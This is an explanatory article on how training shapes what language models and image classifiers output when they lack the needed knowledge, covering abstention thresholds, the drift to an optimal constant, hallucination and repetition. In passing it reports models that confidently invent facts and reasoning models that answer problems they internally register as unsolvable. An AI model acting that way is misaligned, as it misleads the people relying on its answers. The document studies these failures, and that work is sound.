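# Can developers choose what a language model does when it is out of its depth?

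## What it means for a model to be out of its depth

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text, one fragment at a time. It does this in the same way whether or not it has what it needs to answer well. If a prompt asks for an obscure person's birthday, the model will still produce some output, such as a date, an "I don't know", a request for more details, or nonsense. A model's default, or fallback, behaviour is what it tends to output when its input gives it little it can use to find the right answer. Developers have good reason to want to influence this behaviour, because a confident wrong date misleads the person who asked, and a wrong command from a model with access to a company's files can do lasting damage. Whether they can choose the fallback depends on training, which comes in stages.

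### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that, at each point, the word or part of a word that actually came next becomes more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently, even when it has no way of finding the true continuation. It has learned that a date follows "was born on", but often not which date. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on the resulting errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a well-fitted base model's error rate should be at least about the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even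 if every sentence in the data is true.

Supervised finetuning is further training of the pretrained model on example prompts with target responses. It turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Developers can include "I don't know" among the target responses. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and may score higher.

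A later stage of training can reverse the effect of an earlier one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. On most kinds of unanswerable question, the model held back more often as it went through supervised finetuning and then training on human preferences, but less often after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Because each stage has its own training data, "out of distribution", meaning unlike the data a model was trained on, is ambiguous unless the stage is specified. A question can be common in the pretraining text but unlike anything in the finetuning examples.

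### Four situations

The simplest case is a fact the model never learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from China, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. This question has a right answer, and more training text could have supplied it.

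No amount of text would help a model answer a question that has no answer or lacks a necessary detail. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Their benchmark also includes questions that nobody can answer and questions based on a false premise.

A task can also be beyond a model's ability even when the prompt contains all the information needed. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, found the correct answer, one, by spelling out the word and counting.

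Finally, an input may be unlike anything in the model's finetuning. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a component to judge whether answers from Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, were right and to withhold the doubtful ones. They trained it on questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. On new TriviaQA questions, the component let through more answers than a simpler filter, with a smaller share of errors. On NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions, it still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that never answers. The model may well have the knowledge to answer such questions, but the component's ability to judge its answers, learned from one collection, failed to carry over to the other.

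These situations overlap, and some depend on the model as well as the question. The dog's weight is missing for every model, but a birthday may be in one model's training text and not in another's. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for sorting questions into types that stay the same whichever model is being tested. A developer who wants to train a model on unknown facts must first find out which facts that model doesn't know.

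### Why one fallback may not fit all four

"I don't know" is a good response to the birthday question, but it would help the dog owner less than a question about the dog's weight or a formula for the dose. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for asking, answering conditionally or abstaining when a premise is missing. A model that cannot fix a fault in a program may need to undo its half-finished edits. If only the phrasing of a question is unfamiliar, it may be best for the model to answer it.

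Training a model to respond a certain way in one situation may not make it respond that way in another, even when the same words would suit both. During supervised finetuning, Tülu 3 improved on most kinds of unanswerable question but got sharply worse on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that its finetuning data contained few such questions. Research on what happens inside models is consistent with this. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), internal signals of missing information carry over between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, but how far models distinguish one reason from another remains unresolved.

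There is some evidence of wider transfer. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on mathematics problems, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer, then tested it on AbstentionBench, which covers subjects from history to medicine. They used a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model answers an unanswerable question or abstains needlessly. Their model scored 0.677 at its most cautious setting, but only 0.472 at the least cautious setting that still allowed abstention. An ordinary assistant model of about the same size scored 0.590. The benchmark labels each question answerable or unanswerable, with no label for "answerable, but too hard for this model". A good score therefore doesn't show whether the model can tell unanswerable questions from ones that are too hard for it, or is just more willing to abstain. *Know Your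 Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), found that earlier studies disagreed on whether abstention can be a general skill, and left the question open.

### Abstaining, deferring, escalating and refusing

A model that is out of its depth can abstain, defer or escalate. It abstains when it declines to answer because it doesn't know the answer. It defers when it passes the decision to another model or a person, and it escalates when it stops during a task and raises a problem with someone who has authority over it. Abstaining requires only the model's own output, while deferring requires a recipient who can do better. Escalating is harder to train and test because the problem may appear only after many steps, when the model has already changed things. For example, a model moving customer records between two databases might find that the totals don't match. Saying "I don't know"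 wouldn't help at that point, because someone has to learn of the mismatch before the old database is deleted.

Refusal, which means declining a request because it is judged harmful, is different from being out of one's depth. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may be able to explain it. Wen and colleagues count such refusals as a form of abstention, which suits a survey of everything that leads a model not to answer. In a study of fallbacks, however, counting them together could make a model appear more honest about its ignorance when it had only become stricter about dangerous topics.

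Declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety are partly linked inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that both involve a shared commitment to declining, which takes on features of uncertainty or of norms only in the model's final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the internal patterns for declining over unclear questions, missing knowledge and safety partly overlap. Training a model on one kind of declining might therefore change another, so a careful experiment should measure both.

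### When abstaining pays

How often should a model abstain? That depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn a reward r, let a wrong one lose a penalty c, and let abstaining score 0. If the chance of being right is p, the average score from answering is

p × r − (1 − p) × c.

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when p × (r + c) is greater than c. So the model should answer only if

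p > c / (r + c).

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 3 / (1 + 3), or 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better even though the answer is probably right. At 90%, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, which lowers the threshold to zero and makes every guess worth making. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the threshold rule to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject an input.

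If the fallback scores a instead of 0, the threshold becomes (a + c) / (r + c). Handing a question to a colleague takes up the colleague's time, so a may be negative. If a is −0.4 in the example above, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%, and the model should try a few more questions itself instead of handing them over.

All this assumes a usable value for p. A model is calibrated if the chances it gives its answers match how often they are right, so about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance are right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements by OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gets half of all questions right and gives every answer a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding which questions to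 skip.

Leading models of late 2025 fell short of the rule. Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions and stated the scoring in the prompt. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. At stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

### Estimating a chance and learning a default

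A model might come to output "I don't know" at the right moments in two ways. It might estimate its own chance of being right and act on the estimate, as the threshold rule requires, or training might have given it a fixed response to inputs it cannot use, with no estimate involved. The two can look identical on a single question. They behave differently when the stakes change, because a model that follows the rule will abstain more as mistakes become more serious, while a fixed response stays the same.

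Moon ran roughly this test on 12 versions of small open models. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Moon then added a line limiting the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. To check whether the models lacked a good estimate to compare with the threshold, Moon stated in the prompt the probability that a proposed answer was correct, but the threshold still made almost no difference. The added line made the models abstain largely regardless of the odds. When told always to answer, the same models got between 35% and 61% of questions right, so they must have abstained on many questions they could have answered correctly, an error known as over-abstention.

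Other models come closer to acting on an estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the confidence of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, predicted when it abstained. When the model was given no confidence threshold for answering, it tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. When it was given one, it took both the threshold and its own confidence into account, but it gave its confidence too little weight. A one-point increase in confidence offset an increase of only about two thirds of a point in the threshold.

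Whether developers can choose what a model does when it is out of its depth depends mainly on whether training can set a learned default for when the input is of little use, and whether that default holds in situations the training did not cover. Estimation matters here because the model has to separate, at least crudely, the questions it can answer from those it cannot, or the default will appear everywhere. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out steps before answering, register internally that a problem cannot be solved and then answer it anyway. Finetuning such a model would only have to attach a different output to the existing signal.

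## Image classifiers: what networks output far from their training data

Some of the clearest evidence that training can set a default comes from image classifiers, which are much simpler networks than language models. An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest is used as the network's confidence. The classifier outputs these probabilities for any picture, even one that is mostly noise or shows something that isn't on the list. For these networks, "out of distribution" means unlike the labelled examples that developers used to train them for the task.

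Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, a network's outputs tended to drift towards one fixed value. This value was often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best output a network could give without using the input. Many researchers had expected outputs on unfamiliar pictures to be erratic and overconfident.

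### The optimal constant solution

Suppose a network had to give the same output for every input. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far an output is from the correct label, so the best constant output is the one with the lowest average loss over the training data. With N training examples, labels y₁ to y_N and loss L, it is

f* = the f that minimizes (1/N) × Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ).

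The inputs don't appear in the formula. Only the labels and the loss matter, and developers have some control over both.

Squared error, (f − y)², is a common loss for networks that predict a number, where f is the network's output and y is the label. If f is constant, the derivative of the average loss is zero when f equals the mean of the labels, so the mean is the optimal constant output. For a network trained to estimate age from the faces of three people aged 20, 30 and 70, the optimal constant output would be 40.

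Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The constant output with the lowest average loss gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With 70% cats and 30% dogs, a network that always gives "cat" the probability q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. With ten equally common classes, the constant is 10% for each, so a network that drifts towards it appears to lose confidence. But if 95% of the scans in a medical training set were healthy, a classifier that drifted to its constant would call an unreadable scan healthy with 95% confidence.

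Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a mean and a spread, using a loss called Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For this loss, the optimal constant prediction is the mean of all the labels with a wide spread. The networks' predicted spread grew as the inputs became stranger, which helps rule out a simpler explanation of the drift, that every output shrinks on strange inputs.

### Eight datasets and a score for distance

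The experiments used eight training datasets, seven of pictures and one of text. Some of the unfamiliar test data differed naturally from the training data, such as in artistic style, and some consisted of deliberately damaged pictures.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small photos in ten classes | Photos with artificial corruptions of varying strength |
| ImageNet, 200 classes of photos | Sketches, and renditions in other styles |
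| OfficeHome, product pictures | Photos, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| SkinLesionPixels, skin images | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

They used convolutional networks for the pictures and DistilBERT for the reviews. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image. DistilBERT is a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models.

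The researchers scored how unfamiliar each test set was by training a second, simple model to tell its pictures from the training pictures. This model used features from a network already trained on ImageNet to estimate the chance that each picture came from the test set. The score was the average estimate over the test pictures. A score of 0.5 means the model could not tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The researchers then measured the average distance between the main network's outputs and its optimal constant. This distance fell as the score rose, fairly consistently across the losses, types of network and kinds of shift.

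The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their score. If a test set contained only one sort of picture from the training set, the simple model would easily recognize it and give it a high score, even though the main network would handle those pictures well. Their distance measure is also informative only when the test sets have roughly the same mix of labels. The text result is weaker than the others because the researchers kept only the reviews that the classifier got wrong, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident on their mistakes even when the data is familiar. All the distances are averages over a test set, so a trend in them may not hold for an individual picture.

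### How the bias terms come to set the output

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called features, and multiplies it by a table of weights. It then adds a fixed list of numbers, the biases, and passes the result through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If φ stands for the features, W for the weights and b for the biases, the layer computes

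ReLU(W × φ + b).

The product W × φ depends on the picture, while the biases b are the same for every picture. According to Kang and colleagues, an unfamiliar picture makes the product small, so the biases determine the output.

The shrinking begins when features align poorly with the weights. After training, the weights respond strongly to a few combinations of features that were useful on the training pictures, and weakly to the rest. For example, if a layer multiplies the first of two features by 3 and ignores the second, features of (2, 0.5) give 6, but features of (0.5, 2), which are just as large overall, give only 1.5. Kang and colleagues measured how much of the features lay along the directions to which the weights respond most. The share fell as they rotated handwritten digits further or added more noise to CIFAR10 photos.

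Small losses compound from layer to layer. If each of four layers passed on half as much as it does for a familiar picture, a sixteenth of the usual amount would be left at the end. In the measurements, W × φ became consistently smaller in the later layers as the pictures became less like the training data, and the effect grew with depth. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern on sketches and renditions.

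Kang and colleagues then asked what a network would output if the features reaching one of its last layers were all zero. They computed this from the biases alone for two networks, one trained with cross-entropy loss and one with squared-error loss. Both outputs were close to the optimal constant.

The biases may hold that value because networks learn it first. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues found that early in training, their networks gave nearly the same output for every input, and that output matched the average label. The networks learned to tell the inputs apart only later. The researchers proved that this must happen in linear networks with biases, given certain symmetries in the data, and observed it in convolutional networks trained on digits and CIFAR10. The constant output also appeared first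 in some networks without biases, when the inputs had enough in common. Perhaps an unfamiliar picture removes the effect of what a network learned later and leaves what it learned first, but these experiments concern early training and don't test unfamiliar inputs.

Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, may add to the shrinking. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, analysed the last phase of training, when the features of each training class have clustered tightly around their average. For a class outside the training data, they proved that the average feature after t further steps is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. If ηλ were 0.001, 37% would be left after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. However, they define an out-of-distribution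 class as one whose average features are at right angles to all the directions that separate the training classes, so they assume the poor alignment that Kang and colleagues measured. The features of individual inputs may also stay far from the shrinking average.

Transformers may also produce a constant output, for a different reason. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) discusses transformers that receive a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new one. Attention, a transformer's central operation, computes a weighted average of the labelled rows, giving more weight to those that resemble the new row. If none resembles it, the weights even out, so every very distant new row produces the same average and the same prediction. This argument is for an idealized network with one attention layer, and the paper treats it as a limiting case, not as a description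 of real experiments.

### What the theorems assume

Kang and colleagues support their explanation with proofs for a simplified ReLU network that has no biases and sorts inputs into two classes. The inputs have length at most 1, and training proceeds in infinitely small steps until the network fits all its data. The network must also be deeper and wider than another network that could already classify that data correctly. Under these conditions, training tends to produce weights in each layer that respond almost entirely to a single direction. If the features of an unfamiliar input have only a small component in that direction at even one layer, the final output will be small.

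Kang and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to miss the direction because training never adjusted the weights to suit those inputs. Their evidence for this comes from their measurements, since the proof doesn't show it.

In a separate result, the value of a bias added to the last layer depends only on the margin points, the training examples that the network classifies correctly by the smallest margin. The bias approximates the optimal constant if the margin points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. Suppose 90% of the training examples belong to the first class, but the margin points are split evenly between the two classes. The bias would then be zero and favour neither class, although the optimal constant favours the first.

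### A classifier that drifts into abstaining

If the constant depends on the labels and the loss, a developer can choose both so that the constant is a safe action. Kang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR10. A network could name one of the ten classes or abstain. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. The idea was later applied to language models.

They trained the network to predict the points for each of the eleven options, using squared error, and then took the option with the highest prediction. For a clear photo of a car, the right predictions are 1 for "car", −4 for each of the other nine classes and 0 for abstaining. A network that ignored the photo would do best to predict the average for each option. Each class is correct for a tenth of the photos, so its average is

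0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

Abstaining has an average score of 0. As the predictions drift towards these averages, abstaining becomes the highest-scoring option. In the experiment, the network abstained more and more often as noise covered the photos, even though abstaining was not the best choice for any photo in the training data.

An ordinary classifier, trained with cross-entropy to output the best option for each photo, has a different constant. The best option in training is always the true class, so the constant is 10% for each class and 0% for abstaining. As its output drifts toward this constant, the classifier becomes less confident but still picks a class. If its choices are no better than chance, it loses 3.5 points per photo on average.

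With a different penalty or mix of training labels, the network could guess by default instead of abstaining. If a wrong answer lost only 0.1 points, guessing any class would average 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01, slightly better than abstaining. If the penalty stayed at 4 but 85% of the photos showed cars, answering "car" would average 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, and the network would label noise as "car". The network abstains by default only if no class's share of the training labels is above c / (r + c), which is 80% when the penalty is 4.

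On CIFAR10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, the reward-predicting network and the ordinary classifier earned about the same reward on familiar pictures, but the reward-predicting network began to outperform the classifier as the pictures became stranger. Its shortfall against a near-ideal policy, which used the unfamiliar data to calibrate its confidence, was much smaller than its lead over the classifier. The comparison with the classifier favored the reward-predicting network, though, because nothing in the classifier's training could lead it to abstain. A fairer comparison would have given the classifier a fixed rule to abstain below 80% confidence, with no access to the unfamiliar data. Kang and colleagues did not include this comparison, and they say their method is probably not the best available for deciding when to abstain. Their experiment does show that two networks with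 similar results on familiar data can have different defaults, and that the developer's choice of loss can determine which default a network has.

### Why confidence can also rise with distance

A well-known theorem seems to contradict this. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that multiplying almost any input by ever larger numbers pushes a ReLU network's confidence in some class towards 100%.

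The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, its class scores follow a single linear formula, V × x + a, where x is the input and V and a are fixed. If x is multiplied by a growing number α, the result eventually stays in one region. The scores are then α × (V × x) + a, so the gaps between them grow in proportion to α, and softmax turns large gaps into near certainty. With two classes whose scores differ by 0.5α, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5α)), which is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same response to the input in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. A rule to abstain at low confidence fails on such inputs, because the network's confidence is highest there.

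Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of distance. Rotating a digit or blurring a face changes what the picture contains but keeps its pixel values within the usual range, whereas the theorem concerns values that grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so their theorem "does not directly apply" to images, although related techniques can still find images that a network classifies with high confidence.

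Within a layer, the two kinds of distance have opposite effects on W × φ. Poor alignment makes it small compared with the biases, while scaling up the input makes it so large that the biases hardly matter. In the networks without biases that Kang and colleagues analysed, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by 100, so their theorem has to limit the length of the inputs.

The rise in confidence depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from their training data. For ordinary networks, they proposed making half of each training batch noise images and penalizing high confidence on them. In a stronger version, the training program searched near each noise image for the variation that the network classified with the most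 confidence, and trained on that. Confidence fell on noise and on unrelated collections of pictures, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. This method lets developers use examples to set a network's default behavior on unfamiliar inputs, instead of accepting whatever ordinary training produces.

### Layer normalization and an extra class

Layer normalization is a common way to stop numbers inside a network from growing too large. It subtracts the mean of a layer's numbers from each one, then divides by their standard deviation. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so scaling up the original numbers doesn't change the values that later layers receive.

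Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. They proved that if such a network has at least one layer normalization, its expected output stays within a fixed bound for every input, whatever the training data. They also proved that without layer normalization, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Small real networks behaved similarly on simple curves. Those without normalization continued the last trend in a straight line, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

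Ziomek and colleagues also tested whether bounding a network's output with layer normalization makes its predictions more accurate. In one experiment, they trained networks on proteins with smaller surface areas to predict a structural property. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for networks without it. On the smaller ones, the figures were about 60% and 58%. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded output can still be wrong. It also need not be near the optimal constant. In checks by Kang and colleagues, features shrank and aligned less well on unfamiliar pictures whether networks used layer normalization, batch normalization (which rescales using statistics from the training data), or neither. Ziomek and colleagues suggest why the outputs of a network without normalization might not explode on images. Their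 proof of unlimited growth uses training inputs that point in similar directions, but when inputs have very many dimensions, most pairs are close to right angles.

A developer can also build the default into the network as an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) did in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Each ordinary class's score is a weighted sum of the network's final features, but the extra class's score is a weighted sum of their squares, with only positive weights. If the features become ten times larger, the ordinary scores grow about tenfold and the extra score about a hundredfold. Rashid and colleagues proved that this keeps confidence in an ordinary class from approaching 100% as an input is scaled up. In ReLU networks that meet a condition like that of Hein and colleagues,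 scaling up almost any input far enough gives the extra class the highest score. They also note that layer normalization prevents near-certainty far from the training data, but batch normalization does not.

This guarantee works only where the features grow. The features shrank on the pictures that Kang and colleagues tested, and squaring small numbers makes them smaller still, so the extra score would fall back to its bias. For unfamiliar pictures of ordinary brightness, the method depends on the other part of the training, in which Rashid and colleagues gave the network a separate collection of unfamiliar images labelled with the extra class. Its success there depends on what the collection contains.

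### Constants that look like answers

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) accept both the drift to a constant and the opposite behaviour. They claim unlimited divergence only for regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class, with no normalization and no cap on the output. Unlimited divergence describes predicted numbers better than confidence, because a probability can't exceed 1. But Hein and colleagues proved that a probability can approach 1 on the wrong class.

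One example is a network trained on the curve x² for x between −3 and 3. With ReLU, its output continues beyond 3 as a nearly straight line and reaches about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. With the sigmoid function, which levels off for large inputs in both directions, the output flattens near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both values are far from the best constant guess, which is 3, the mean of x² over the training range. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved that sigmoid networks with a single input and a single output always flatten to constants that depend on the trained weights. A flat output far from the training data therefore doesn't show that a network has returned to its best constant guess.

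Rocha and colleagues consider the drift to a constant in some ways more dangerous than divergence, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible value. If a network that estimates ages says the person in a damaged photo is 400 years old, anyone can see the error, but if it gives the average age in its training data, the failure looks like an ordinary estimate. The reward-predicting network avoids this problem because its constant leads to an action that people can recognize as abstaining.

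### Two kinds of input that defeat the drift

Kang and colleagues describe two cases in which outputs moved away from the constant as inputs became less familiar. The first involved adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network fail. They changed the pixels of handwritten digits in the direction that most increased a classifier's loss. The altered digits scored as more unfamiliar than the originals, yet the outputs were farther from the optimal constant, and the features were larger at every layer. This is probably because the alteration aligns the features with the weights, which keeps the features from shrinking. A default that relies on shrinking features therefore offers little protection against someone who can choose the input.

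In the second case, which involved no attacker, Kang and colleagues altered the photos given to the network that estimated ages from faces. When they blurred the photos, the outputs moved towards the network's constant. When they added impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the picture, the features grew and the outputs moved farther from the constant, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues are not sure why, but suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture, which impulse noise adds and blur removes, as a sign of wrinkles. If they are right, the noisy photos were unfamiliar as a whole but contained a lot of the texture to which the weights respond strongly, so the network estimated higher ages instead of falling back on its constant.

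## Pretrained language models: repetition, broken text and invented facts

An image classifier gives one output per picture, whereas a language model outputs hundreds of words, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) studied what language models do when they lack the knowledge they need and haven't been trained to say so. It distinguished three fallbacks. In sequence repetition, the model repeats earlier text word for word. Degenerate text follows a pattern without being an exact copy, such as the same sentence with a different name each time. In a hallucination, the model outputs a plausible but false fact. The tested models came out in 2023 and 2024, so the results describe older models, and newer work has confirmed only parts of them.

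### Asking for more facts than exist

To make the models uncertain, the researchers asked for more facts than exist. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by "1." on a new line, although the rings have only five colours. They wrote 95 such questions on well-known subjects and took another 100 list questions from an existing collection based on Wikipedia. They then replaced the names in the Wikipedia questions with invented ones, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura, so that no correct answer existed. The models also wrote biographies of 125 people, from the famous to the very obscure.

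Most of the comparisons used Pythia, a family of eight open models of different sizes trained on the same data. Its developers released 154 copies of each model from different points in pretraining. The other families were OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The researchers also tested instruction-tuned versions, which are finetuned to follow requests.

A program split each output into separate facts. The first time a fact appeared, it counted as correct or hallucinated, and every later appearance counted as a repetition. In one example, a model listed the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and filled the remaining 12 lines by repeating the last four. The five extra bodies are real but aren't planets, so they counted as hallucinations. Degenerate text is harder to count, so the comparisons between models cover only repetition and hallucination.

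### Stronger models repeat less and invent more

Larger Pythia models listed more correct facts, repeated themselves less and invented more. The same happened when the prompt didn't ask for a set number of items, so the models were free to stop. With that prompt, repeated facts fell from an average of 16.4 in smaller models to 9.7 in larger ones, while invented facts rose from 2.9 to 6.2. None of the models abstained on the questions about invented names. Hallucinations made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and over 30% of those from larger models.

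Longer pretraining had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a mid-sized Pythia model mostly repeated itself. With more training, it gave more correct facts and more invented ones. Instruction tuning also made models repeat themselves less and invent more, except for the largest Llama 3 model. Its instruction-tuned version often stopped early or changed the subject, so it gave fewer facts of every kind, but the share that were invented stayed about the same.

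This ordering probably reflects what a model has learned to produce. A model can repeat a line by copying earlier text, but it can invent a convincing manga title only if it has learned what manga titles look like. As a model gets better at producing true facts, it also gets better at producing false ones that resemble them.

A prompt alone did not reliably make the models stop when they ran out of answers. Ivgi and colleagues showed the base models three short lists that ended when the answers ran out. Llama 2 and Llama 3 often followed the example and moved on to another topic, but Pythia and OLMo still invented more than seven facts per list on average. When the researchers told the instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all of them invented more facts than before.

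### The reverse order within one long output

Within a single output, the models went through the fallbacks in the opposite order. They usually began with correct facts, moved to invented ones and ended in repetition. In a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, a smaller Llama 3 model began with mostly correct facts about her films, then made up names for her parents and brothers. It later rephrased what it had written, and finally repeated it word for word.

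The researchers compared the order of the facts with random orderings, and the difference was far too large to be chance for every model and dataset they tested. The labelling explains part of the difference, because a fact can count as a repetition only after it has appeared once. But the labelling doesn't force correct facts to come before invented ones.

To measure degenerate text, the researchers divided the number of distinct tokens in a text by its total number of tokens. Wikipedia biographies of up to 512 tokens usually scored between 0.7 and 0.8, while the weaker models' biographies fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. The score fell gradually, so degenerate text seems to be a stage on the way to exact repetition.

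### Random sampling hides the failure

The models so far mostly used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Many applications instead draw the next token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, those probabilities stay the same at T = 1 and become about 94% and 6% at T = 0.5.

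When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature for the largest Pythia model, it repeated itself less but invented more facts and gave fewer correct ones. They found the same pattern with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens.

Suppose a model has listed all five colours of the Olympic rings and, on each of the 20 remaining lines, assigns a 90% probability to repeating one of them and 10% to naming a new one. Greedy decoding repeats a colour on all 20 lines. With sampling at T = 1, the chance of 20 repetitions is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the list will probably contain at least one new colour, which must be wrong. Sampling can also miss a correct answer. If the first token of that answer has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling misses it about half the time. Readers notice a repeated list at once, but they have to check an invented entry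 to know that it is false.

### A constant fallback when each word becomes input

Predicting the next token is a form of classification in which each token in the vocabulary is a class, so the optimal constant solution is each token's share of the training text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that as a model becomes less confident about the next token, its probabilities move closer to these shares. This resembles how image classifiers drift towards a constant.

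However, a constant set of probabilities doesn't produce a constant text, because decoding picks a single token, and the text doesn't record how uncertain the model was. For example, a model might spread its probability over dozens of cities after "Haru Tanemura was born in". Once decoding picks "Osaka", the model can easily continue with a sentence about a childhood there.

The optimal constant can also lead to a loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, considered n equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. The training text takes the correct step with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it takes an easy step that is the same in every situation, such as restating a known fact. They proved that a model unable to tell the situations apart does best to give

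- the easy step a probability of p, and
- each of the n correct steps a probability of (1 − p) / n.

If the easy step has a probability of 30% and five correct steps share the rest equally, each correct step gets 14%. Greedy decoding then always takes the easy step, although it was taken only 30% of the time in the training text. If that step leads back to the same situation, the model takes it again. The researchers trained small transformers to find paths through a graph with these proportions, and the models got stuck in such loops at low temperature. Models also assign a repetition a higher probability the longer it continues.

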